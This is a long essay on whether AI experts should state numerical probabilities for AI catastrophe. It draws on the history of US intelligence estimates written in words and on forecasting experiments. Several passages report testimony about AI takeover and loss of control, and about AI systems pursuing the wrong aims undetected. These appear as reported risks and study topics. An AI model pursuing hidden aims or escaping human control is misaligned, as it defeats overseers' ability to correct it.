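# When experts decline to give numbers on AI risk and timelines

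## What declining to give a number means and what may follow

Some AI experts give a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, or a year by which they expect it to outperform human experts. Others decline to do either. They argue, among other things, that no data could support such a figure and that the public would mistake a guess for a finding. Critics answer that governments and companies have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that when experts keep quiet, less informed people give estimates instead. US intelligence analysts and climate scientists had much the same dispute decades earlier, which left some record of what happens when experts decline to give numbers.

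On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills to regulate AI, held a hearing on AI safety. Its Speaker, Julie Menin, asked executives from AI companies to quantify the risks under discussion. Shane Cahill of Meta replied that he did not have the precise framework in front of him, and Menin called the inability to quantify the risk "troubling at best", according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. An OpenAI executive could not give a specific number either. Menin called that answer "flippant", according to 710 WOR's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026).

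These company witnesses were policy staff, not researchers, and an outsider cannot tell whether any of them had a figure in mind and withheld it. Former researchers at the same hearing did give estimates. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

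### Ways of declining

An expert can refuse to give a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the danger is large but objects to people exchanging figures for p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines p(doom) as a best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, though speakers differ on what counts as one. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records his complaint that the number works socially as a sort of astrological sign. Other refusals may have more to do with publicity. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, a commentary on an interview with the then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said his way of handling probabilities was plausibly smart public relations, given how people react to a particular p(doom). A listener can learn very little from a bare refusal, because the expert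 may think the chance is tiny, large or impossible for anyone to estimate.

Many experts answer in words instead, saying that the risk is "serious" or that catastrophe "may well" happen. Drawing on almost fourteen years of writing US intelligence estimates, Sherman Kent complained in *Words of Estimative Probability* that phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" let a writer suggest odds without stating any. He wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", without modifiers, for important events whose chances they could not estimate. Readers would then know that the writer had no estimate of the odds, and might start making contingency plans. Coxon's "more likely than not" is also a verbal answer, but it puts the probability above 50%.

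Experts can also publish scenarios, descriptions of possible futures, without saying how likely they are. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, mentions a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios in each class. A reader can learn a good deal from such a classification about how a catastrophe would unfold, but not how likely any version of it is. There is a reasonable case for this approach. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but it was little use because the planners had not thought seriously about whether that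 power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A good scenario would have helped them more than a better forecast, though it would not have told them how much money to stake on it.

The least visible way to decline is to leave the uncertain part out of a total. Suppose an agency puts the chance of an AI disaster this decade at 1% from terrorist misuse and 2% from accidents in infrastructure, and omits loss of control because its experts could not agree on a figure. It publishes a total of about 3%, with a footnote noting the omission. Anyone who skips the footnote will take 3% as the whole risk and so treat the risk from loss of control as zero, a figure that none of the agency's experts may have been willing to defend.

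### Subjective probability, confidence and false precision

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. This is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how strongly a person expects something, whether or not frequency data exist. Anyone can check the one-in-four chance of drawing a diamond by repeatedly drawing from a shuffled deck, but nobody can rerun the next decade to check Hubinger's estimate. Subjective probabilities can still be tested across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred different events, about ten of them should happen. The match between stated probabilities and outcomes is the forecaster's calibration. Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's method as tying each forecast to an objective measure,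 setting a deadline and waiting, but he notes that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction.

The probability an analyst gives an event is separate from how well grounded that probability is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the difference with two analysts who each give an election candidate a 50% chance. One has done a rigorous study that shows an even race. The other has not looked into it and has no reason to favour either side. The first analyst's estimate warrants more confidence, though the number is the same. Friedman and Zeckhauser break confidence down into the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion a reasonable person could hold, and how far new information would move the estimate.

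Their most telling case is the reverse, a judgment of high likelihood made with low confidence. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on al-Kibar, a site where Syria was reportedly building a nuclear reactor. Hayden recalled having no real doubt that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. But he could find none of the other parts such a programme would need, so he gave the judgment with low confidence, and Bush decided against a strike.

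An expert who distrusts his own estimate can therefore still give it and say how little it rests on. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, came close to this when he told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Some testimony at the New York hearing was also more about confidence than likelihood. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the field was already poor at noticing when an AI system has the wrong aims and would get worse at it, and that the field resembled psychology more than engineering. If he is right, a low estimate from a company's own tests deserves less trust than it might seem to.

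Reticent experts fear false precision, which means stating a figure more exactly, or with more apparent authority, than the evidence supports. When Kent tried to match words to odds, he first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, then saw that the distinctions were "unjustifiably sharp" for the data that intelligence analysts had. He cut the scale to five steps and put a margin on each, so that "probable" meant about 75%, give or take about 12 points.

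Even a round figure can seem more authoritative than it is. Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly writes that the figure "sounds scientific". Her own article shows how easily a number loses the conditions attached to it. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later gives his estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030.

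### What a decision takes for granted

A witness can decline to estimate a risk, but the council still has to vote on the bill. Suppose a precaution costs C and would entirely remove a possible loss L, and let p be the probability of that loss if nobody acts. Doing nothing then costs p × L on average, while the precaution costs C for certain. It is worth taking when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

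With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. At p = 1%, the expected loss is 0.5, so the precaution costs more than it saves. At p = 10%, the expected loss is 5, so the precaution saves five times what it costs. An official who pays for it is acting as though p were above 2%, and one who turns it down is acting as though p were below 2%, so either decision relies on an implicit probability even if nobody has stated one.

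This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that having no number keeps probability out of the matter. It is a weaker argument for demanding an exact number, because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below 2%. An expert whose range is 5% to 40% can settle the question without narrowing it. If the range is 0.5% to 10%, the question stays open, and more work on the estimate could change the decision. Some published figures are also too imprecise to settle it. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2030 figure is below the 2% threshold, but "less than 5%" could fall on either side. Menin might have got a more useful answer by asking the executives whether the risk was above 2%, though she would have needed to ask about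 a different threshold for each bill, because the threshold depends on the bill's cost.

Most real precautions only reduce a risk. If one lowers the probability from p to q, the test becomes (p − q) × L > C, and what matters is the size of the reduction. Gowers reasons this way. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position on extinction risk, yet he thinks that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, the work would surely be worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Yudkowsky similarly defended an earlier essay by saying that it concerned changes in the log-odds of survival (the logarithm of the odds) and never gave an absolute number. This reduces the need to know p but doesn't quite remove it, because a risk must be at least 0.1% before anyone can cut it by 0.1 percentage points.

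The weakest step is inferring a low p from inaction. An official who thinks p is 5% today may still wait because a cheap study due next month could change the estimate. Or the official may think that likelihood alone does not justify acting. By Hayden's account, Bush left al-Kibar alone because his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, which was hard to show with a low-confidence estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that classical decision theory gives the reliability of evidence no direct role here, since a 10% estimate produces the same expected loss whether the evidence for it is weak or strong. Many people nonetheless believe that a government should not do harm without concrete evidence. The threshold is therefore what an official would have to believe for expected loss alone to justify the choice, which may differ from what the official does believe.

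The threshold also depends on L, so people who disagree about how to value human extinction will disagree about it by orders of magnitude. If L rises from 50 to 50,000, the threshold drops to 0.002%, and whether p is 3% or 30% then hardly matters to the decision.

### The substitution claim

If decisions depend on a probability, its source matters. The substitution claim is that when experts give no number, less-informed people supply one and decision-makers use it. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made a version of this claim in criticizing emissions scenarios that came without likelihoods. As a criticism of expert silence, the claim has four parts, any of which could be false even if the others are true: readers supply their own figure, the figure comes from people who know less than the experts, it is worse than the experts' figure would have been, and the decision is worse as a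 result.

The part of the claim that is easiest to take for granted is that readers supply their own figure when experts give none. Evidence for it would be a memo, model or budget that relies on a probability no expert gave. Readers might instead leave the figure blank, decide on other grounds, or press the expert again, as Menin did. Lay figures that appear where experts have already given theirs are stronger evidence against the claim, because expert silence can't have caused them. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) notes that President Donald Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". That word implies a probability near zero, and he used it when well-known researchers' estimates of 10% and more were circulating widely. Shendruk's "by 2030" is a smaller example, in which a reader accidentally turned an expert's forecast into a new and more alarming one.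 If lay figures are about as common in fields where experts give numbers as in fields where they don't, this part of the claim is doubtful.

When some witnesses decline to give a number, the figures people use instead come from whoever else speaks, who may or may not be less informed. At the New York hearing, the companies' policy staff gave no figure, and the available figures came from former researchers at the same companies, who presumably knew more about the technology than the policy staff did. Those figures could still be unrepresentative, because researchers who resign and testify may be more alarmed than colleagues who stay and say nothing.

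To show that the substitute figure is worse, someone has to know what the silent expert would have said. Occasionally the expert discloses it later, or colleagues with similar knowledge answer the same question. If the event has a deadline, the outcome can show which figure was closer. The claim that the substitute is worse fails if lay forecasters turn out to be as well calibrated as specialists, and it is hard even to state if the specialists' own figures vary so widely that the substitute falls well within their range. No one will be able to score forecasts of extinction. The closest alternative is a record on smaller harms, and the Automatic AI Risks Outlook covers losses that start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can at least observe.

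An inaccurate figure does not always lead to a bad decision. With the 2% threshold, an official who assumes 10% when the experts would have said 30% is off by a factor of three but still takes the right precaution. An official who assumes 1% when the experts would have said 5% skips the precaution, which saves a cost of 1 but accepts an expected loss of 2.5. Evidence against this last part would be cases where both figures fall on the same side of the threshold, or where the decision depended on something else, such as cost, law or party. These cases are difficult to separate in practice. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that more lawmakers were calling for regulation after warnings from two Anthropic researchers. Hubinger had given a figure of 10%, but it came just after Coxon's public resignation over the same fears, and the lawmakers might have made the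 same calls without that figure.

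## US intelligence estimates written in words

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates issued NIE 29-51, on the chance that Yugoslavia would be invaded that year. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) gives senior officials the agreed view of the US intelligence agencies. The drafters could not tell what the Kremlin would do, but they had seen military and propaganda preparations in the Soviet satellite states and wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

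A few days later, by Kent's account, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, then the office's deputy director, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed on the wording, and was startled himself to find that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

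Some twenty specialists had worked on the draft, and an interagency committee had approved it. Nobody had noticed the disagreement, because members who thought an attack unlikely and members who expected one could all accept the same sentence. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on the earlier ones.

This case partly fits the substitution claim. The planners wanted odds, and when the estimate gave none, they supplied their own. But they did so by interpreting the experts' phrase, and they believed they were using the experts' judgment. It is also hard to show that their figure was worse. The board had not agreed on a figure, and a reading well below 65% could easily fall within the board's own range. No invasion came in 1951, so the planners' lower odds were more accurate than Kent's on this one question. That is weak evidence,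 since an event with a 65% chance still fails to happen about one time in three. Kent mentions no decision that depended on the misreading.

### Kent's table and the poets

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, decided that the estimators had been treating two kinds of uncertainty as one. Sometimes there is evidence to support odds. A bookmaker can say that the odds against a three-legged horse are overwhelming, even though any of the ten horses at the starting gate could win. In other cases, such as when a government hides its plans well, an analyst may know only that something is neither certain nor impossible. Kent reserved the word "possible", on its own, for those cases. For everything else, he and Foster drew up a table that assigned odds to five phrases.

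*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gave the agencies their first shared official scale of this kind with percentages, more than sixty years after the Yugoslav estimate. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

| Kent's phrase | Kent's odds | Directive 203 terms | Directive 203 band |
|---|---|---|---|
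| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| | | very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| | | very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
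| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

Directive 203 has no counterpart to Kent's bare "possible", so an analyst who cannot estimate the odds has no standard word for saying so. Its lowest category, "almost no chance", is also rather coarse for anyone worried about rare disasters, because it covers both 1% and 5%. In the earlier example of a precaution with a 2% threshold, an official should reject the precaution at 1% and adopt it at 5%.

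Kent called the colleagues who resisted his table "poets", a word he admitted he meant to sound a little disapproving, and counted himself among the "mathematicians". One of the poets replied that Kent was no mathematician and resembled sociologists who use artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". This charge of false precision in words has some merit. If an analyst has only a hunch, agreeing that "probable" means 75% does not improve it. The poets also defended phrases such as "may well". They argued that everybody knew the evidence in such cases could not support "probably", but that the phrase still gave readers some sense of the odds, which they would lose if it were cut.

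The poets' best point was about readers. Kent granted that probably as many poets read estimates as wrote them, and that these readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer had chosen it. "I am not reconciled; I deplore it," he wrote. *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on his career, reports that he said he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet" when a colleague worried that quoting odds would make the agency seem like a betting shop.

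Those who wanted fixed definitions for these words also disagreed about what the definitions should be. The CIA's photo-interpreters had their own official definitions, in which "probable" meant roughly what Kent called "almost certain", and "possible" meant roughly what he called "probable". Kent also found a problem that consistent usage would not solve. An analyst who follows his table has to call a 30% chance "improbable", and many readers will then stop worrying, even though a 30% chance of an invasion is alarming. Writing "30%" would avoid this problem, though Kent thought that a few more words could also do so.

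By 1964 he had given up hope of printing the table in the back of every estimate. A few copies hung on office walls.

### "A fair chance"

The experts in the Yugoslav case had never settled on a number, but ten years later the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had one and left it out of a report to the president. Before President John F. Kennedy approved the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, he asked the Chiefs to evaluate the plan. Among themselves, they put the chance that the exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said that he and his colleagues had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story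 from a 1979 history by Peter Wyden.

A little arithmetic shows how much could depend on the phrase. Let G be the value of success, F the cost of failure and p the chance of success. Compared with calling the operation off, going ahead is worthwhile on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently G/F > (1 − p)/p.

With a 30% chance of success, going ahead made sense only if the benefit of success was more than 2.3 times the harm of failure. Nobody recorded the odds Kennedy had in mind, but if he took "a fair chance" to mean 60%, the benefit had only to exceed two-thirds of the harm. A president who put the ratio somewhere between those two figures would have gone ahead if he read "a fair chance" that way, but refused if he had been told 30%.

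Of the intelligence cases, the Bay of Pigs comes closest to supporting the whole substitution claim. The reader supplied his own odds, which were more optimistic than the figure the experts had agreed on, and the invasion failed. Gray came to believe that his wording had enabled a strategic blunder, and Kennedy resented not having had a clearer warning. But both men had reason to remember it that way, because a misread adjective is easier to accept as the cause of a disaster than a bad decision. Gray also gave his account in 1977, sixteen years after the event. The Chiefs had an estimate and put it into words badly, which is easier to correct than being unable to estimate the odds.

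### Official practice since the 1970s

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried using percentages in its reports in 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial to complaints from senior Pentagon officials about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA that May, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too. In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgment was right and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material.

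The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinions, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. The readers who approved believed the percentages increased their confidence in the information and in the agency's judgment. That can count as a success, but someone worried about false precision would also predict it, because the evidence behind the judgments had not changed. The agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters, which had rated the quality of the evidence.

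From July 1976 until at least August 1977, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put percentages on all major judgments in one of its main report series. Marchio thinks the practice lapsed mainly because its sponsors left, and he adds that many readers had never much wanted it. The 97 producers and consumers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", even though they did not all take the words to mean the same thing. Several analysts who took part in the trial warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more exact than it was. One of them, Don Mathis, also noted that the agency had not consistently tracked whether its judgments proved accurate. Without the prompt feedback that weather forecasters get, DIA's analysts had no way to learn whether events they rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

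Between 1992 and 1994, at least four NIEs, including ones on Croatia, Iraq and Russia, still gave odds or percentages for key judgments. But words remained the norm, and they were sometimes very uninformative. In the 2002 estimate that wrongly credited Saddam Hussein with active weapons programmes, analysts wrote "we assess" and "we judge", which showed that a claim was uncertain but gave readers almost no idea how uncertain.

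After that failure the National Intelligence Council, which produces the NIEs, began to print an explanation of its vocabulary in them. "Might" meant that analysts could not assess the likelihood, much like Kent's "possible". "We cannot rule out" marked an unlikely event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. The council still refused to use figures, explaining in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal made a similar objection in a leading textbook on intelligence, asking what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. A defender of numbers could reply that a subjective probability measures conviction. Researchers have since tested whether analysts can make such fine distinctions reliably.

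Directive 203, signed in January 2015, was a compromise. Analysts must express likelihood using one of the standard sets of terms, in which each term has a published percentage band. If they also state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", it must go in a separate sentence. Under another provision, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Kent had suspected that motive in himself and his colleagues. He thought they used phrases like "serious possibility" because these seemed to convey something definite without making the writer responsible for it.

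The same year, the DIA told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages, reversing what it had tried in 1976. Readers who saw "likely" would have to look up its band, and would learn only that the chance was between 55% and 80%.

Analysts do not always use the scale they are given. Friedman and colleagues point to the January 2017 intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election, which printed the full list of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how probable this was or about how good the evidence was. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst says that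 only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she had written or edited used the Directive 203 framework. That is one person's impression, but it suggests that Kent was right to fear the poets' reply about readers, and that their reply applies to writers as well. The former analyst wants four broad bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

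The directive is still in force and was on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in July 2026. Its current text adds a requirement that analysts receive annual training in the standards. The intelligence law that Congress passed in December 2025 includes a section on such training, according to the text published by the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025).

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026, would legally require analysts who give a likelihood to use Directive 203's terms. Agencies would also have to measure how well their analysts follow the standards. The bill's accuracy standard copies much of the directive's but omits the instruction not to avoid difficult judgments. If the Senate version became law as written, that instruction would still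 appear only in the directive.

### The bin Laden estimates

In 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to act against a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. His advisers gave him odds, as Kent had wanted, but their figures differed, and Obama concluded that the chance was "fifty-fifty". The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman criticizes this conclusion in his book *War and Chance*. According to a review of the book by a CIA officer under the pen name Heard (2019), Friedman thinks Obama should have taken the advisers' figures to mean a chance of about two-thirds.

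Suppose three equally well-informed advisers put the chance of an event at 40%, 70% and 90%. The average is 67%. Their wide disagreement is a good reason to have little confidence in that figure, but someone who concludes that the chance is therefore 50% has confused low confidence with a middling likelihood. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) make a related criticism of the intelligence agencies. Drawing on nearly 400 declassified National Intelligence Estimates and on texts about analysts' methods, they argue that analysts try to eliminate uncertainty, which is often impossible, when they should assess it.

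The president has a partial defence. Averaging works best when advisers have separate evidence or make separate mistakes. If they all rely on the same thin evidence, three high figures may be little more informative than one, and a president who remembered the confident error about Iraq's weapons might reasonably discount them all. Heard agrees with Friedman that officials who ask for numbers should be prepared to use them. But he finds the book strangely free of politics, and thinks existing commitments, bureaucratic fights and domestic pressures explain much of what Friedman treats as bad reasoning about probability.

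Obama ordered the raid, and US forces found and killed bin Laden. If the president did underestimate the odds, the mistake would have mattered only if he had called the raid off, because anyone willing to go in at 50% should also be willing at 67%. By the arithmetic used for the Bay of Pigs, the gain from success must exceed the loss from failure at 50%, but only half that loss at 67%. Kennedy's misreading was more dangerous because it made the invasion look more likely to succeed than his advisers thought it was.

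Obama's advisers gave him numbers, and he still replaced them with one of his own, which weakens the case for blaming expert silence when officials make up their own odds. The numbers did leave a clearer record, however. Friedman can say roughly how far the president departed from his advisers because they had stated their odds, whereas Kent had to ask board members what they had meant in the Yugoslav estimate.

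### The threat to ask someone else

The State Department planners, Kennedy and Obama all assigned their own odds to what experts had told them. None is known to have taken a figure from an outsider who knew less.

Kent encountered the substitution claim in his work, as a threat that officials would turn to less knowledgeable people if his analysts gave no estimate. By convention, the analysts could not simply write that something was impossible to estimate. When they tried, he says, officials asked what they were paid for, or resorted to "a combination of blackmail and flattery". In his example, a planner wants to know how many long-range missiles China will have in mid-1970, and their type and performance. The planner concedes that nobody expects great accuracy, but says that the analysts are the experts and that it would be too bad to have to go to others "who know far less about it than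 you".

The analysts gave in, with what Kent calls grave reservations. They avoided the word "estimate" and called the results "intelligence assumptions for planning". They used ranges and explained where the evidence stopped and speculation began. Once, they had to produce tables of how a foreign government might divide a hypothetical stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They feared that someone would separate the tables from the written warnings, so they overprinted each table in red with an instruction not to use it without the warnings.

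Kent does not say whether the red ink worked or whether any planner carried out the threat. His account is therefore good evidence that experts feared planners would substitute their own guesses, but not that planners did so. That fear led experts to give the planner figures they did not think they could estimate, and those figures carried the authority of the intelligence agencies. If the experts had no relevant knowledge, the planner's own guess might have served just as well, and nobody would have mistaken it for intelligence. If they knew even a little, such as how many missiles China's factories could possibly build, their range would have been worth having. The case for answering depends on whether the experts had such knowledge, which Kent's example does not establish.

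The threat is easier to carry out today. Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that political and military leaders can now buy analysis from a growing number of commercial services, many of which use AI, and that the agencies supply a shrinking share of what decision-makers read. The piece doesn't cite any official who turned to a vendor for a probability because the agencies had not given one.

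Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as rough probabilities, are a more direct source of rival figures. The 2027 bill would bar intelligence staff from betting on matters they had nonpublic information about through their work, both during their employment and for two years after they left, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Staff who placed such bets could leak secrets or profit from them. The ban would also mean that people without clearances, who can't read the classified estimates, would see market odds on a coup or an invasion set by bettors without access to the secret evidence.

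## Experiments comparing words with numbers

Researchers can answer Lowenthal's question about 6-in-10 and 7-in-10 chances by collecting many forecasts, waiting for the outcomes, and checking whether events that people rated at 70% happened more often than events they rated at 60%. They can also replace both figures with a single value and measure how much less accurate the forecasts become.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the stated probability, and count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

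(p − outcome)²

and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a worse average than that would have done better by claiming to know nothing.

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster puts some events at 95%. Her expected score on them is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. An editor then changes "95%" to "probable", and readers take the word to mean 75%, as Kent intended. The expected score becomes 0.95 × 0.25² + 0.05 × 0.75² = 0.0875, almost twice as bad, although the forecaster knows exactly what she knew before. In general, if events of some kind happen with frequency q and she states p, her expected score is

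q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The q(1 − q) part comes from the unpredictability of the events, and (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong figure.

Rounding can also improve accuracy. If events the forecaster puts at 95% happen only 80% of the time, changing her figure to 75% cuts the penalty from 0.0225 to 0.0025. So if analysts are overconfident enough, vague words could make their forecasts more accurate, and an agency would have a good reason not to let them use percentages.

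### Rounding forecasts to words

Friedman and colleagues tested this in a 2018 study using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers scored the forecasts, rounded each one to the midpoint of a wider band, and scored them again.

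They tried several sets of bands to imitate how intelligence analysts write. Two bands stand for phrases like "we judge", which mean only that a claim is more likely true than false. Three bands stand for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the official terms in Directive 203. The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score.

| Forecasters | Average score before rounding | Seven official bands | Three bands | Two bands |
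|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each tournament year. Rounding hurt their scores the most because their forecasts were the most accurate, but the 562% is partly an effect of dividing by very small numbers. A forecaster who says 99% and is right scores 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 625 times as high, though 75% was still a decent forecast. On the median question, rounding to two bands made superforecasters' scores 142% worse, and rounding to the official bands made them 1.7% worse.

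These results count against "we judge" and against using confidence levels as a substitute for odds. They count much less against Directive 203, whose scale reduced the average forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. But the method assumes that readers know the official bands and take each word to mean the midpoint of its band. Nobody in the tournament made or interpreted forecasts in words, so the study measures how much accuracy is lost by using a vague scale when communication is otherwise perfect.

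On Lowenthal's question, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide, so a superforecaster's 60% and 70% are different forecasts. The researchers' statistical model implies only about four usable bands for an ordinary forecaster of average skill, though that may be an underestimate, because small differences are hard to detect in people who made fewer forecasts. Education and skill with numbers made little difference to how finely people could forecast, but an hour of training in probability helped, as did working in a team, so Kent's poets could probably have learned to make finer forecasts.

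Many estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are low, and the results for low probabilities are more mixed. The researchers rounded forecasts of 14% or less, and of 86% or more, to the midpoints of seven equal bands, so that 2% and 12% both became about 7%. This made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, scores were 3.4% worse on average, and the median score improved very slightly. Superforecasters could distinguish a 2% chance from a 12% chance, but it's doubtful that most other people could.

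The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer horizons within their data, but they warn that the data cannot describe forecasts that look several years ahead.

### Do numbers make readers reckless?

The National Intelligence Council refused to print percentages because they would imply too much rigour. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). If numbers make a guess look like a measurement, officials who read them should be more willing to act, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or be less interested in waiting for more information. The study involved 407 national security officials, most of them military officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people from an online survey platform.

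In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces. Half saw the odds in words and half in percentages. In one version of the rescue, for example, participants read that the hostages were either "likely" or 65% likely to be at the suspected compound. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information.

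All three predictions failed. Online participants who saw numbers supported the actions 0.45 points less on average. In the main sample of 208 officials, the drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.49). In a second group of 199 officials, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and willingness to wait rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

The two groups of officials may disagree less than these averages suggest. The second group read only the middle version of the hostage story, with the 65% figure. On that version, numbers also lowered support by 0.92 points in the main sample and 0.98 in the online sample. The researchers leave the reason open. One possibility is that readers given numbers could multiply them. If the hostages are 65% likely to be there, and the rescuers are 80% likely to get them out alive if they are, the chance of success is 52%. Readers given "likely" and "very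 likely" have no reason to think the chance is close to even. The story also put the chance of harming civilians at 35%, where the other half of the sample read "unlikely", which raises the worry Kent had about "improbable".

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that seeing a percentage makes officials act hastily, but weaker evidence about how people interpret a number once it is public. This is because both versions of the hostage story said that the analysts considered their judgments subjective and their information incomplete. Jake Gold complained that people hear "10%" without any such warning, and no group in this experiment saw a number without one.

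### Do numbers make estimators overconfident?

Participants in the second experiment made the estimates themselves. The officials in the main sample and 1,561 people online answered 35 questions, mostly about facts, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser converted all the answers to the same seven values before scoring them, so that nobody gained or lost from using a finer scale.

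The people who used percentages did worse. Their Brier scores were between 6% and 14% higher among officials, depending on how the researchers translated the phrases into numbers, and between 4% and 11% higher online. This was because they were overconfident. Officials who answered in percentages were 26 points away from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for those who used words. When fairly sure of something, an official giving a percentage may start at 100% and come down to 95%, whereas one choosing from a list of phrases may settle for "very likely".

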